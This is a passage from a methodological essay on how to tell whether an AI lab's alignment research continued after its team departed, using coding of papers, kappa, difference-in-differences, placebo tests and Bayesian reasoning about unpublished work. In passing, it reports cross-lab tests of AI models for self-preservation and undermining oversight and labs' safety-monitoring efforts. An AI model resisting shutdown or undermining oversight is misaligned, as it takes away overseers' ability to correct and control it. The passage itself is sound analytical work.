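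Broad categories can also hide changes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, lists weak-to-strong generalization under "Learning from Feedback". If a team moved to this subject from ordinary training with human feedback, its work would still fall in the same chapter.

### Human feedback after it became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of a technique that came to be used beyond its original purpose. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, published the standard early version in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behavior and chose the better clip. A program learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways the program predicted people would prefer.

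"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) aimed to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. It reported that people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions, few enough to make human oversight practical. This work is very close to the 2016 problem of scalable oversight, although the paper's title mentions only human preferences.

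In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This was an alignment result because the model did more of what people wanted, but the training also made it a much better product. RLHF then became a standard part of training commercial chatbots.

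Researchers still consider the technique central to the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 influential alignment papers by hand, starting from four it treats as canonical. These are the 2017 and 2022 papers above and two from Anthropic, and all four use human preferences to train or evaluate AI systems.

Much of the later work says little about why human preferences are the right target, according to Dönmez and Falenska. In their corpus, 75 of the 281 papers treat alignment as a matter of collecting and optimizing preferences. These papers tend to apply to any subject, and the available preference data largely shapes them. Across the corpus, annotators most often labeled what a paper was trying to align as "underspecified", doing so for 69 papers. These counts do not prove that researchers lost interest in safety, since the corpus covers only computational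 linguistics and the annotators worked from titles and abstracts.

RLHF papers are therefore poor evidence that a safety agenda survived a departure. Almost any company that trains chatbots will publish something on human feedback, whether or not anyone there is still interested in the earlier team's research problem. The way a paper measures success is a better guide. A paper that tests whether users prefer the new model's answers is probably about product quality, while one that tests whether people can catch errors they would otherwise have missed is closer to oversight. When a paper reports both, the analyst has to decide which result the study was mainly designed to measure.

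### How to detect relabeling

An analyst can separate the name from the work in five steps:

1. **Mask the labels.** Replace names such as "superalignment" with a neutral term in every title and abstract, and remove authors, employers and dates.
2. **Describe each paper.** Write one sentence each on its problem, its method and how it measures success, using definitions drawn up from the old team's papers.
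3. **Have two people do this separately.** Mix in papers on neighboring subjects, so that the readers can't assume that everything belongs to the line.
4. **Report how often they agreed** before they discussed their answers.
5. **Compare the reference lists** of the papers they judged to be similar.

The second step has precedents. In *Predicting Research Trends From Arxiv*, Eger and colleagues (2019) had one of their group code the abstracts of 200 highly cited papers by task, method and goal. Language models can now do similar coding on a much larger scale. *RAP* (2026) used one to extract details including the field, research problem and technical focus from 356,357 arXiv papers. This could help an analyst find candidates, but it is not a substitute for a blind reader, because a well-known paper may be in the model's training data and be identifiable even with the labels removed. Human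 specialists may recognize it too, so at least one reader should be someone who doesn't work closely with the researchers in that line.

Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two readers judge 40 papers, 20 from the Lab A and Lab B example and 20 on neighboring subjects. They agree that 16 papers address the line's problem and that 18 do not. They disagree on the other 6, and each reader says yes to 3 of those. Observed agreement is 34/40 = 0.85. Each reader says yes to 19 of the 40 papers, or 47.5%, so chance agreement is 0.475² + 0.525² ≈ 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.70.

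The neighboring papers greatly affect kappa. If almost all the papers belonged to the line, the readers might both say yes to 32, both say no to 2 and again disagree on 6. They would still agree on 85%, but kappa would be only about 0.31, because two people who say yes to nearly everything will usually agree by chance.

Published values suggest that 0.70 would be a good result for a first attempt. In Dönmez and Falenska's study, three annotators first decided which papers were about alignment. Their average kappa for the first 50 papers was 0.55, with pairs of annotators ranging from 0.42 to 0.79. After they discussed their disagreements, the average rose to 0.80 for the next 50. Deciding whether two papers address the same problem is probably harder than deciding whether one is about alignment, so an analyst should plan a practice round on papers that will not count.

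Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how their papers engage with the other field, then scored 272 of the papers themselves. Kappa between their scores and the model's was 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair of values is more informative about whether other readers would reach the same scores independently, because the second pair shows how far the model's reasons could persuade them.

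Checking the reference lists guards against a different mistake, treating two groups that work on the same problem as one line of research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that even in safety papers with no real engagement with AI ethics, 28% of the categories came from the ethics list. Researchers can work on overlapping problems without building on each other's work. A later paper may be an independent effort if it addresses the old team's problem but shares no more references with the team's papers (a measure called bibliographic coupling) than neighboring papers do.

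Suppose both readers say that all four of Lab A's later papers address the old problem with the old methods, although none uses the old name. If the papers also share many references with the earlier ones, the line continued under a new label. If the readers find the same problem but different methods, the verdict is "changed into something else". If kappa is very low, the definitions are too vague to support a verdict, and the analyst should revise them and start again with new readers.

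### When a changed agenda becomes a new one

Careful reading can establish what changed, but people can still disagree about whether the result is a new agenda. One view is that the problem defines the agenda, so OpenAI's move from studying circuits by hand to using sparse autoencoders was progress within one agenda, since researchers should replace their methods when better ones appear. The philosopher Imre Lakatos similarly argued that a scientific research program keeps its central assumptions while the theories around them change.

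If an agenda is defined by its problem, an analyst can make almost any agenda appear to continue by describing the problem broadly enough. "Making AI systems do what people want" covers RLHF, superalignment and most product work. On the opposite view, methods distinguish one agenda from another, because they determine which skills, software and unfinished experiments would be lost if the team left. A company that drops a method may lose all of these even if it still cares about the problem.

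Gradual change makes the dispute harder to settle. Suppose Lab A's topic shares had moved from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in the first year and to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the second. The similarity is about 0.91 for the first step and 0.89 for the second, so each year's work looks like a continuation of the last. But the similarity between the old team's work and the second year's is only 0.62. An insider may sincerely say that the agenda never stopped, while an outsider who compares the first and last papers sees a different agenda.

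A test that requires both the problem and the methods to continue, and that compares later papers with the old team's own, favors the outsider's view. It is stricter than Arb Research's test, which similar aims alone can satisfy. The stricter test is more useful for finding out whether a company kept a particular capability, while Arb Research's makes more sense for a funder who mainly wants to know whether anyone there is still working on the problem.

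## Separating the effect of a departure from the trend of the field

Once an analyst has decided which papers belong to a research line, they can say whether it continued at each lab, but whether the departure caused the change is harder to establish. Lab A's line in the earlier example fell from 10 papers in two years to 4. Interest in the topic may have been fading everywhere, or the lab may have moved its budget to something else, and either would have shrunk the line somewhat even if nobody had left.

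A team may also leave because its research is already being cut. If a company halves a team's computing budget in January and the team leaves in June, the budget cut explains both the departure and the missing papers. Evidence from university labs suggests that funding trouble can come before departures. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) tracked laboratory staff around the expiry of research grants. Staff of labs with a single major grant fared clearly worse from the year it expired, and the estimated harm grew over the next five years, while staff of labs with several grants saw no clear change.

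### Subtracting the trend

Difference-in-differences removes any trend that the line shares with a comparable line that lost nobody:

effect = (line after − line before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Lab A's line fell from 5 papers a year to 2. If a comparable line at the same lab fell from 5 to 4, the estimate is:

(2 − 5) − (4 − 5) = −3 + 1 = −2 papers a year

By this estimate, the research line would have produced about 4 papers a year if the team had stayed, so the field's trend accounts for a third of the fall in output.

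The estimate is very uncertain because the counts are small. If papers follow a Poisson process, the variance of a two-year count is about equal to the count. The four counts are 10, 4, 10 and 8, so the standard error is √32 / 2 ≈ 2.8 papers a year. An estimate of −2 papers a year is therefore compatible with no effect.

The estimate can also depend on whether the analyst compares counts or percentages. If the comparison line had fallen from 10 papers a year to 8, subtracting counts would give (2 − 5) − (8 − 10) = −1. The same 20% fall would have taken Lab A's line from 5 to 4. Lab A's line actually fell to 2, so the estimate using percentages would again be −2. Percentages usually make more sense for lines of different sizes, but the analyst should choose before seeing the results.

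Both versions assume that the two lines would have moved in parallel without the departure. We can't check this directly, because we can't observe what Lab A would have published if its team had stayed, but earlier years provide an indirect test. Suppose that in the two years before the "before" period, Lab A's line published 7 papers a year and the comparison line 5. The same formula then gives (5 − 7) − (5 − 5) = −2. This is as large as the supposed effect of the departure, but it happened while the whole team was still there.

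With more data, an analyst can run an event study, which estimates the gap separately for each year. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* compared scientists who stuck closely to their earlier topics with those who did not, before and after the rise of deep learning. The estimates for the years before 2013 showed no sign that the groups were already diverging (p = 0.347 for impact and 0.505 for productivity). The gap in impact stayed near zero until 2015 and then widened through 2022, a delay that a single before-and-after figure would have hidden. The paper does not claim to have identified a causal effect. For a research line with five papers a year, passing this kind of test is even weaker evidence, because the test could miss the start of a serious decline.

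The comparison line must also be unaffected by the departure. A second line at Lab A shares the lab's budget and publication rules, but stayers may switch to it. If they add one paper a year to that line, it would have fallen from 5 to 3 without them, and the correct estimate of the departure's effect is (2 − 5) − (3 − 5) = −1, half the original figure. A line on the same topic at another lab avoids this problem and reflects the topic's popularity, but the other lab may have different finances. Lab B is unsuitable because the movers now work there. Estimates from more than one comparison are worth reporting.

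### Citations before and after 2,894 moves

In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) applied the method to citations. They studied 9,483 elite life scientists in the United States, selected for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Between 1975 and 2004, 2,894 of these scientists moved to another academic institution at least 50 miles away. Azoulay and colleagues dated the moves from CVs, obituaries and other biographical records.

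They focused on papers and patents from before each move, since a new employer cannot change the quality of finished work. They matched each paper with one by a scientist who stayed. Both papers had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and a similar citation history, and the elite scientist had to be in the same position on the author list (first, middle or last). In one pair, two articles published in *Cell* in 1981 had 73 and 67 citations by 1985. Masayasu Nomura, who led the work on one of them, moved from the University of Wisconsin to the University of California, Irvine in 1986.

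Such close matching excludes most papers. The researchers found partners for only 10,249 of 40,023 papers, or about 26%. Also requiring the scientists to be of the same gender would have cut the share to about 10%, while allowing matches from different journals would have raised it to 70%. At a match rate of 26%, a line of research with 10 papers would keep two or three.

For each pair, Azoulay and colleagues compared the change in yearly citations after the move, leaving out self-citations. They defined the origin and destination as circles with a radius of 25 miles around the employer. Scientists who stayed had no destination, so each received a random one from the places that movers went to. The table shows the estimated change in citations per year for each earlier paper or patent, with standard errors in brackets:

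| Type of citation | From the origin | From the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing papers | +0.026 (0.026) | +0.069 (0.015) |
| Patents citing papers | −0.026 (0.012) | +0.007 (0.006) |
| Patents citing patents | −0.121 (0.036) | +0.041 (0.017) |

Papers from the origin cited the movers' old work about as often as before. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.025 to +0.077 citations a year, so a large fall is unlikely. Patents from the origin cited it less. The chapter's text gives the fall in patent citations to papers as a quarter of a citation a year, but the table gives about a tenth of that.

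After researchers moved, papers from their destinations cited their old work more, by about 7 citations a year for every 100 old papers. This increase is small in absolute terms but large for places that had rarely cited the work. By the end of the study period, the movers' old papers had more than twice as many citations at the destination as the matched papers had at their random locations. The increase was larger for papers from 1995 to 2003 (0.164 citations a year per paper) than for older ones (0.046), so it did not disappear once researchers could easily read each other's work online.

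Some of these changes began before the moves. Citations from the destination started to rise two years before the move, probably because institutions recruit people whose work they already use. Patent-to-patent citations at the origin began to fall almost four years before the move, although this early decline was small and imprecisely estimated. Azoulay and colleagues point out that scientists may leave because local companies have lost interest in their ideas.

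Steady citations from the origin do not show that research continued there, because many of them could be ceremonial, as the researchers acknowledge. The origin is also a geographic area that can include several employers. If a university closed the mover's lab but a hospital across town kept citing the lab's papers, the origin's citations would hold steady even though nobody at the university still worked on the problem.

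The results also transfer poorly to AI laboratories. The study included only scientists who started at academic institutions, and it excluded those who left for industry. A move from OpenAI to Anthropic would not qualify, because both are companies in San Francisco. A professor's former colleagues can usually keep studying what they like, while a company can reassign its staff and keep the code and data when people leave. More than 80% of the patent citations in the study came from companies, so the fall in those citations may better indicate what happens in industry than the steady paper citations. But it shows how companies responded when a nearby academic left, not when they lost their own researchers.

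### Projecting each mover's earlier trend

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, by Yan and Ni, measures papers as well as citations. It compares 11,535 professors who changed US universities between 2011 and 2020 with more than 200,000 who did not move. Actual output differed from the projection of each mover's earlier trend by about 3% on average and 5% at most.

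The estimated effect of moving depended heavily on the comparison. Compared with other professors, and without correcting for earlier trends, movers published about 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year after the move than in the year before it. But their output had already been rising. Yan and Ni then matched each of 6,837 movers with three non-movers of the same department and rank who had similar earlier output and had earned their PhDs within two years of the mover. In that comparison, the move changed output by less than 1%.

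The same projection could be applied to a research line. Suppose Lab A's line had 7, 6 and 4 papers in the three years before the departure. A straight line fitted to these points predicts about 2.7 papers in the first year after it and 1.2 in the second, an average of 1.9. The actual 2 papers a year would almost match the old trend, so the departure would seem to have had no effect. But three points are a weak basis for a forecast, and by the third year the fitted line predicts a negative number of papers. Averaging over thousands of professors smooths out such errors, but this isn't possible for a single team.

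The study also shares an important limitation with the research on citations. It excluded professors who left academia, and it followed the people who moved rather than the departments they left.

### Exits unrelated to the work's prospects

Studying deaths helps separate the effect of losing a researcher from the effects of whatever makes people change jobs. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers similar to each scientist's recent work. They then compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

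After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield relative to the comparison group, while papers by other researchers rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by 5.2%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, and the growth in papers by other researchers appeared after both sudden deaths and deaths that followed long illnesses.

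*Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* (2011) cites an earlier finding that collaborators of a star scientist published 5% to 8% less after the star's death. That figure covers all their work, while the 20.7% covers only the star's subfields. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many co-authors kept publishing but on other subjects.

The outsiders often did not continue the old work. The number of their papers citing the dead scientist rose by about 8%, while the number that did not cite the scientist rose by about 16%. Papers that cited earlier work from the subfield did not increase. Researchers can therefore remain active in a subject while the original line of work fades, and a count of papers on the topic would not show this.

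This is stronger evidence of cause than most studies of careers offer. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026), which infers the direction of cause from career totals, calls designs based on sudden losses "considerably more decisive" than its own. But a death is a poor model of a team's departure, because it removes one person from the whole field, while a departure takes several people from one organization and may leave them working on the same problem at a competitor. The study of deaths also measured entire subfields, so it cannot show whether the dead scientist's own institution continued the work.

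### What a handful of departures can show

Few whole alignment teams have departed, and standard statistical tests can fail badly with so few cases. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations with no real effect and 100 comparison units. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one affected unit and 15% of the time with five. The usual formula cannot measure how much a single affected unit varies by chance, so it treats that variation as zero.

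A placebo test estimates chance variation using teams that had no departures. The analyst can pretend that these teams lost members on the same date as Lab A and calculate an effect for each. Suppose nine placebo teams give estimates of +3, +1, +1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −3 papers a year. Three of these are at least as far from zero as Lab A's estimate of −2. Including Lab A, that makes 4 out of 10, or a p-value of 0.4, so the fall is unremarkable.

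With nine placebo teams, the p-value could not be lower than 0.1, even if Lab A's output had collapsed. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that a test at the 5% level needs at least about 20 comparison units, and there may not be 20 comparable alignment teams with public records. The test also assumes that chance variation in output is equally large for every team. Small teams tend to have larger percentage swings, so a small team's departure can look unusual next to large placebo teams even when nothing unusual happened.

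Using placebo dates avoids comparing different teams. The analyst pretends that the departure happened earlier and checks whether the same line of research often had changes of similar size. This requires a long and fairly stable history. With six years of data before the departure and two-year periods on each side, there are only three possible dates, and their periods overlap. Many alignment teams have much shorter histories. For example, OpenAI announced its superalignment program ten months before Jan Leike left. Rapid growth in the field also makes earlier years a poor guide to normal variation.

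If no single line is a good comparison, an analyst can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several lines that matches the affected line's earlier output. Economists have used this method to study one-off events such as German reunification. Suppose Lab A's line had 4 papers and then 6 in the two years before the departure. One comparison line had 2 and 4, and another had 6 and 8, so their average matches Lab A's line exactly. If the comparison lines later average 3 and 6 papers a year, the synthetic control averages 4.5. If Lab A's line averages 2 over the same period, the estimated effect is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 papers a year.

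A perfect match over two years is easy to get by luck. With ten comparison lines, many different mixes could match those years equally well but give different estimates of what would have happened next. The method also can't produce a trend that none of the comparison lines had. If Lab A's line was the only one of its kind, or was growing faster than all the others, no mix of them can match it. An analyst can drop one comparison line at a time and see how much the estimate changes.

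Combining estimates from several departures gives slightly stronger evidence than a single estimate. If departures had no effect and chance errors were equally likely in both directions, the probability that all the estimates would be negative is 1 in 8 for three independent departures and 1 in 32 for five. But departures from the same company in the same year are not independent, because one budget decision or dispute may have caused them all. Analysts are also more likely to study departures that made the news. If most of those involved teams whose work was already being cut, all five estimates could be negative even if the departures had no effect.

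## When the work continues but is not published

A research line's paper count can fall after its team leaves because the lab publishes less of its work. Suppose Lab A finished 20 studies in the two years before the team left and, with new staff, another 20 in the two years after. If it published half of the first group and a fifth of the second, the count would fall from 10 papers to 4, as in the earlier example, even though the research had continued. Comparing the line with one at another lab would not correct for this, because the other lab has its own rules about publishing.

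### From a finished study to a public paper

Before outsiders can count a study, someone has to find the time to write it up. Managers, lawyers and security staff may then check whether it would help a competitor, cause legal trouble or show attackers a weakness. They can approve it, ask for cuts, block it, or delay it for a set period (an embargo).

Delaney and colleagues give three reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. Some of this research also makes AI systems more capable, so competitors could profit from it. Foreign governments could read it too, which may matter for national security. And researchers may just not want to write a paper. A departure probably makes this last problem worse, because the people who would have written up the team's unfinished studies may have left.

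These reasons apply to some subjects more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, but some work on robustness to deliberate attacks could show attackers how to get past a company's defenses. Even within the same company, a year without papers is therefore weaker evidence that robustness research has ended than that interpretability research has.

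### Publication policies at the main companies

*Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, February 2024) reported that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. A company's total paper count can therefore stay high even after it stops publishing on one subject.

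The most detailed account concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management sometimes embargoed papers for up to six months and blocked others entirely. The blocked papers included some with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

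DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The change is therefore well established, but the evidence for its scale comes from a few mostly anonymous scientists. The account is mainly about generative AI and competition, so it is hard to tell how much it applies to alignment papers, although research on vulnerabilities in AI systems would count as safety research under most definitions.

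Some of the scientists said the restrictions were their direct reason for leaving. In such cases, the publication policy explains both the departures and the missing papers, as a budget cut would.

An embargo also adds to the ordinary lag between work and publication. At a lab that holds every paper for six months, a twelve-month transition period makes more sense than the six months suggested earlier. If the lab introduced the embargo in the month the team left, no papers appear for the first six months, and a one-year window includes only half of that year's work.

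The complaints about OpenAI concern policy and economics. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, left in October 2024. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* quotes him as saying that it was hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because the company had a high profile and reviewed its outputs from many angles. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites a December 2025 Wired report that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. In eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, OpenAI replied that its work covers disruptions as well as benefits. If reviewers do hold back unflattering economic results, they might do the same with alignment results,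 but these complaints are only indirect evidence of that.

A dispute in October 2026 concerned how much control OpenAI and Anthropic should have over what outside evaluators of their models could publish. Reuters reported, in a story The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that both companies had sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what people need to know to judge a model's risks. Although the dispute was about outsiders' reports, alignment researchers inside a company probably often face the same conflict when they want to publish.

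### Fewer company papers at conferences

Conference records also suggest that companies have changed how they publish. Gnewuch and colleagues found that the share of papers with industry funding at ten leading AI conferences rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suspect that companies were moving to arXiv and their own websites, which are cheaper and faster, though they also mention cost-cutting. Because they identified funding from acknowledgments, which authors sometimes leave out, the true shares were probably higher.

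*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) looked at authors' employers instead and found a similar pattern. The share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. The remaining industry papers document their experiments better than before, perhaps because they are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the missing papers are mostly those closest to companies' products, and alignment research on a company's own models could easily be among them.

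Neither result shows that companies became more secretive. Both measures are shares, which also fall when universities publish more, and the funding data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. An analyst who collects preprints can still find a paper that moves from a conference to arXiv. The figures are a good reason not to rely on conference proceedings but weak evidence that research has vanished.

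### What a year without papers is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the absence of papers should change an analyst's mind. Let p be the probability, before looking, that the line continues. Let s be the probability that a continuing line produces no public paper in a year, and t the probability that a stopped line produces none. After a year without papers, the probability that the line continues is:

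p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × t)

The following inputs are illustrative, not measured. Suppose p is 50% and t is 0.95, since a stopped line may still have a delayed paper on the way. At an open laboratory, where s is 0.05, the result is:

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5%

At a restrictive one, where s is 0.40, it is:

0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

So the same empty year nearly settles the question at the first lab and leaves it open at the second. The starting probability matters too:

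| Probability before looking | After a year without papers, open lab | After a year without papers, restrictive lab |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 80% | 17% | 63% |

A value of 0.40 implies a fairly strict policy. If papers follow a Poisson process, a research line that would yield three papers a year without restrictions has a 5% chance of a year with no papers. To raise that chance to 40%, the lab would have to hold back about 70% of the papers.

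A second year without papers may add very little evidence. If the two years were independent, the estimate for the restrictive lab would fall from 30% to about 15%. But if the 0.40 reflects a 40% chance that management has banned all publication on the subject, the estimate would stay near 30%, because a banned line of work would produce no papers however long the analyst waited.

Finding a paper is much stronger evidence than finding none. With the same inputs, one paper raises the probability of continuity to 95% at the open lab and 92% at the restrictive one. Embargoes weaken this evidence because they can delay a paper until after the work has stopped. If a research line that had stopped had a 30% chance of a late paper instead of 5%, one paper at the restrictive lab would raise the probability only to 67%.

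An analyst can roughly estimate s from other lines at the same lab that are known to be active. If 4 out of 10 such lines published nothing in a year, s is about 0.40, but with so few lines the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. With a prior of 50%, the probability that the work continues is then between 15% and 42%. The estimate of s is also probably too low, because outsiders are more likely to know about lines that publish.

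### When a line only seems to have moved

If the origin lab restricts publication and the destination lab is open, a line of research can appear to have moved when both labs are pursuing it. In that case, with the values of s used above and assuming the labs publish independently, the chance that the destination publishes in a given year and the origin does not is 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, and that year's data would look exactly like a move.

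Even when both labs publish, the lab with fewer papers may have done more studies. In the earlier example, Lab A published 4 papers after the departure and Lab B published 6. If Lab A publishes 30% of its studies and Lab B publishes all of them, Lab A did about 13 studies, more than twice as many as Lab B.

Teams may quite often move from a less open lab to a more open one, since researchers who leave because they can't publish will presumably look for an employer that lets them. Checking publication rates for unrelated research lines at both labs helps show whether work has stopped or is just not being published. If Lab A now publishes about a third as much as it used to on each of its safety lines, a change in policy explains the drop better than the loss of one team. If publications have dropped only on this line, either the work has stopped or the lab restricts publication on that subject.

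### Traces other than papers

System cards, which companies publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards, can show that a method is still in use. If a card reports results from the old team's test, someone at the company can still run it. This does not mean anyone is still developing the test, since the old team may have automated it before leaving.

Companies also publish broader reports. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, and OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning model behavior, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Such reports show that a company is paying attention to an area, but they are usually too general to link to the problem and methods of one line of research.

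Laboratory blog posts can be nearly as good evidence as papers when they describe new experiments and name the people who ran them. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for problems such as self-preservation and undermining oversight. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that they released the results in separate blog posts. A search limited to papers could miss these results.

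Essays are weaker evidence that the work continues. When Google DeepMind opened its DeepMind Institute in September 2026, two of the company's safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, wrote one of the first essays. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, they argued that developers need not accept models whose reasoning is harder to check. The essay is good evidence that they still care about the problem, but not that anyone at the company is running experiments on it.

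A job advertisement that names the research line's problem and methods shows that a manager had permission to hire for it. But the company may never fill the post, or may leave an old advertisement online after its plans change. The lack of an advertisement is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because a fully staffed team doesn't need one.

Code repositories show when each change was made and often which account made it. If a known employee adds a substantial new feature a year after the team leaves, that is strong evidence of continued work at the company, while a small repair might only keep old code running. Many companies also develop code privately and release it all at once, so the release date can be long after the work was done. A company's early commitment to openness is a poor guide to whether it will release later work. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes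 that OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage researchers to publish code and would share any patents, but it has since kept many of its models proprietary.

Patents name inventors and usually an owner, so they help link work to a company. Most countries publish applications about 18 months after filing, which is too late to help with a recent departure. An application can also describe an invention that the old team finished before leaving. Many alignment methods are probably never patented, because companies have little to gain from owning them.

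Acknowledgments can reveal someone who stayed when the team left and still advises on the problem, such as an employee thanked for comments on a university paper. They do not show whether that person does any research on it, and they appear only when somebody else publishes.

Current and former employees can give the most direct evidence, since they can say whether a project is still running. However, a former employee knows about the project only up to when they left, and a current employee may know only about their own team. It is better to ask them whether anyone is still working on a specific problem with a specific method than whether the company still takes safety seriously.

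Contracts can also bias what employees say. In October 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain objected to a clause that barred them from criticizing the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff the company would not enforce it against people who left, and Google dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, but existing contracts did not change. Someone bound by such a clause can safely say a project continues, but may hesitate to say the company abandoned it. Public statements would then make research lines seem more active than they are.

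Whistleblower protections probably help little with this. British law overrides contract terms that would stop workers from reporting matters such as crimes or dangers to health and safety, and OpenAI (2026) has published a policy that protects employees' right to raise concerns, including about AI safety. But closing a research project is usually neither a crime nor an immediate danger, and the right to raise concerns does not allow employees to describe confidential research.

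Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal systems are a new source of information about unpublished work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators at the lowest of three planned levels of access need approval to publish. METR could in principle confirm whether a team exists and what it works on, but its task is to assess risks, so it may never have a reason to mention a particular research line.

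Analysts can also combine these traces with Bayes' rule. Suppose a job advertisement for the line is five times as likely if the line continues as if it has stopped. At the restrictive lab, the advertisement would raise the estimate after a year without publications from 30% to about 68%. A blog post that repeats the advertisement would add almost nothing, because both come from the same company and perhaps the same plan. A former employee's account would add more, since it doesn't depend on what the company chose to announce.

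### When the verdict should be "cannot be told"

An analyst can calculate the probability that the work continues with the lowest and the highest plausible values of s. A workable rule is to conclude "ended" only if both results are below 10%, a threshold set by convention. With s between 0.05 and 0.10, a starting probability of 50% and t at 0.95, the results are 5% and just under 10%, so "ended" is defensible. With the interval for s estimated from ten lines, the results are 15% and 42%, so the verdict should be "cannot be told".

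The same verdict applies if the traces show that work continues but not who does it. For example, a system card might show that the method is still in use without naming any researchers. The analyst then can't choose between "continued by the same people" and "continued by others", and should note that the only doubt is about who is doing the work.

A critic could object that this rewards secrecy, because a company that publishes nothing can never receive the verdict "ended". The objection is fair if the purpose is to hold companies to their promises, and it is then reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company and report that it has given no public evidence of continuing the work. That is a judgment about accountability, so it can be correct even if a dozen people are still working on the problem. The practical loss to researchers elsewhere is much the same whether the work has stopped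 or continues unpublished, because they can't build on results they never see.

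## Whether the work belonged to a team or to individuals

Even when a lab publishes all its work, its papers can mislead readers about who keeps a research line going. Suppose that Dana, one of the five people who moved to Lab B, is an author of five of the lab's six later papers on the line. The work then seems to depend more on Dana than on the lab, and it might move with her if she resigned. A reader who sees only that six papers have a Lab B byline may wrongly conclude that the lab has adopted the old team's agenda.

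An analyst can make the same mistake about Lab A, where the agenda began. If Dana was an author of nine of Lab A's 10 earlier papers, the "team's agenda" may have been mostly hers. Lab B's work is classified as "continued by the same people" whether one mover or five continue the agenda, so the analyst needs further tests to tell these cases apart.

### What happens to an inventor's ideas after a move

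Patent citations offer some evidence of how much a new employer uses a recruit's ideas. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) estimated that firms cited an inventor's earlier patents about 219% more often after hiring the inventor. Their 2010 working paper of the same title put the increase at 202% and described the method in detail.

They started with 3,976 patents from 1981 to 1990, each by a single inventor who later moved to another firm. They paired each one with a patent from the same year and technology class, by an inventor at a different firm who did not move. Then they counted the hiring firm's citations to both:

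| Citations per patent per year from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
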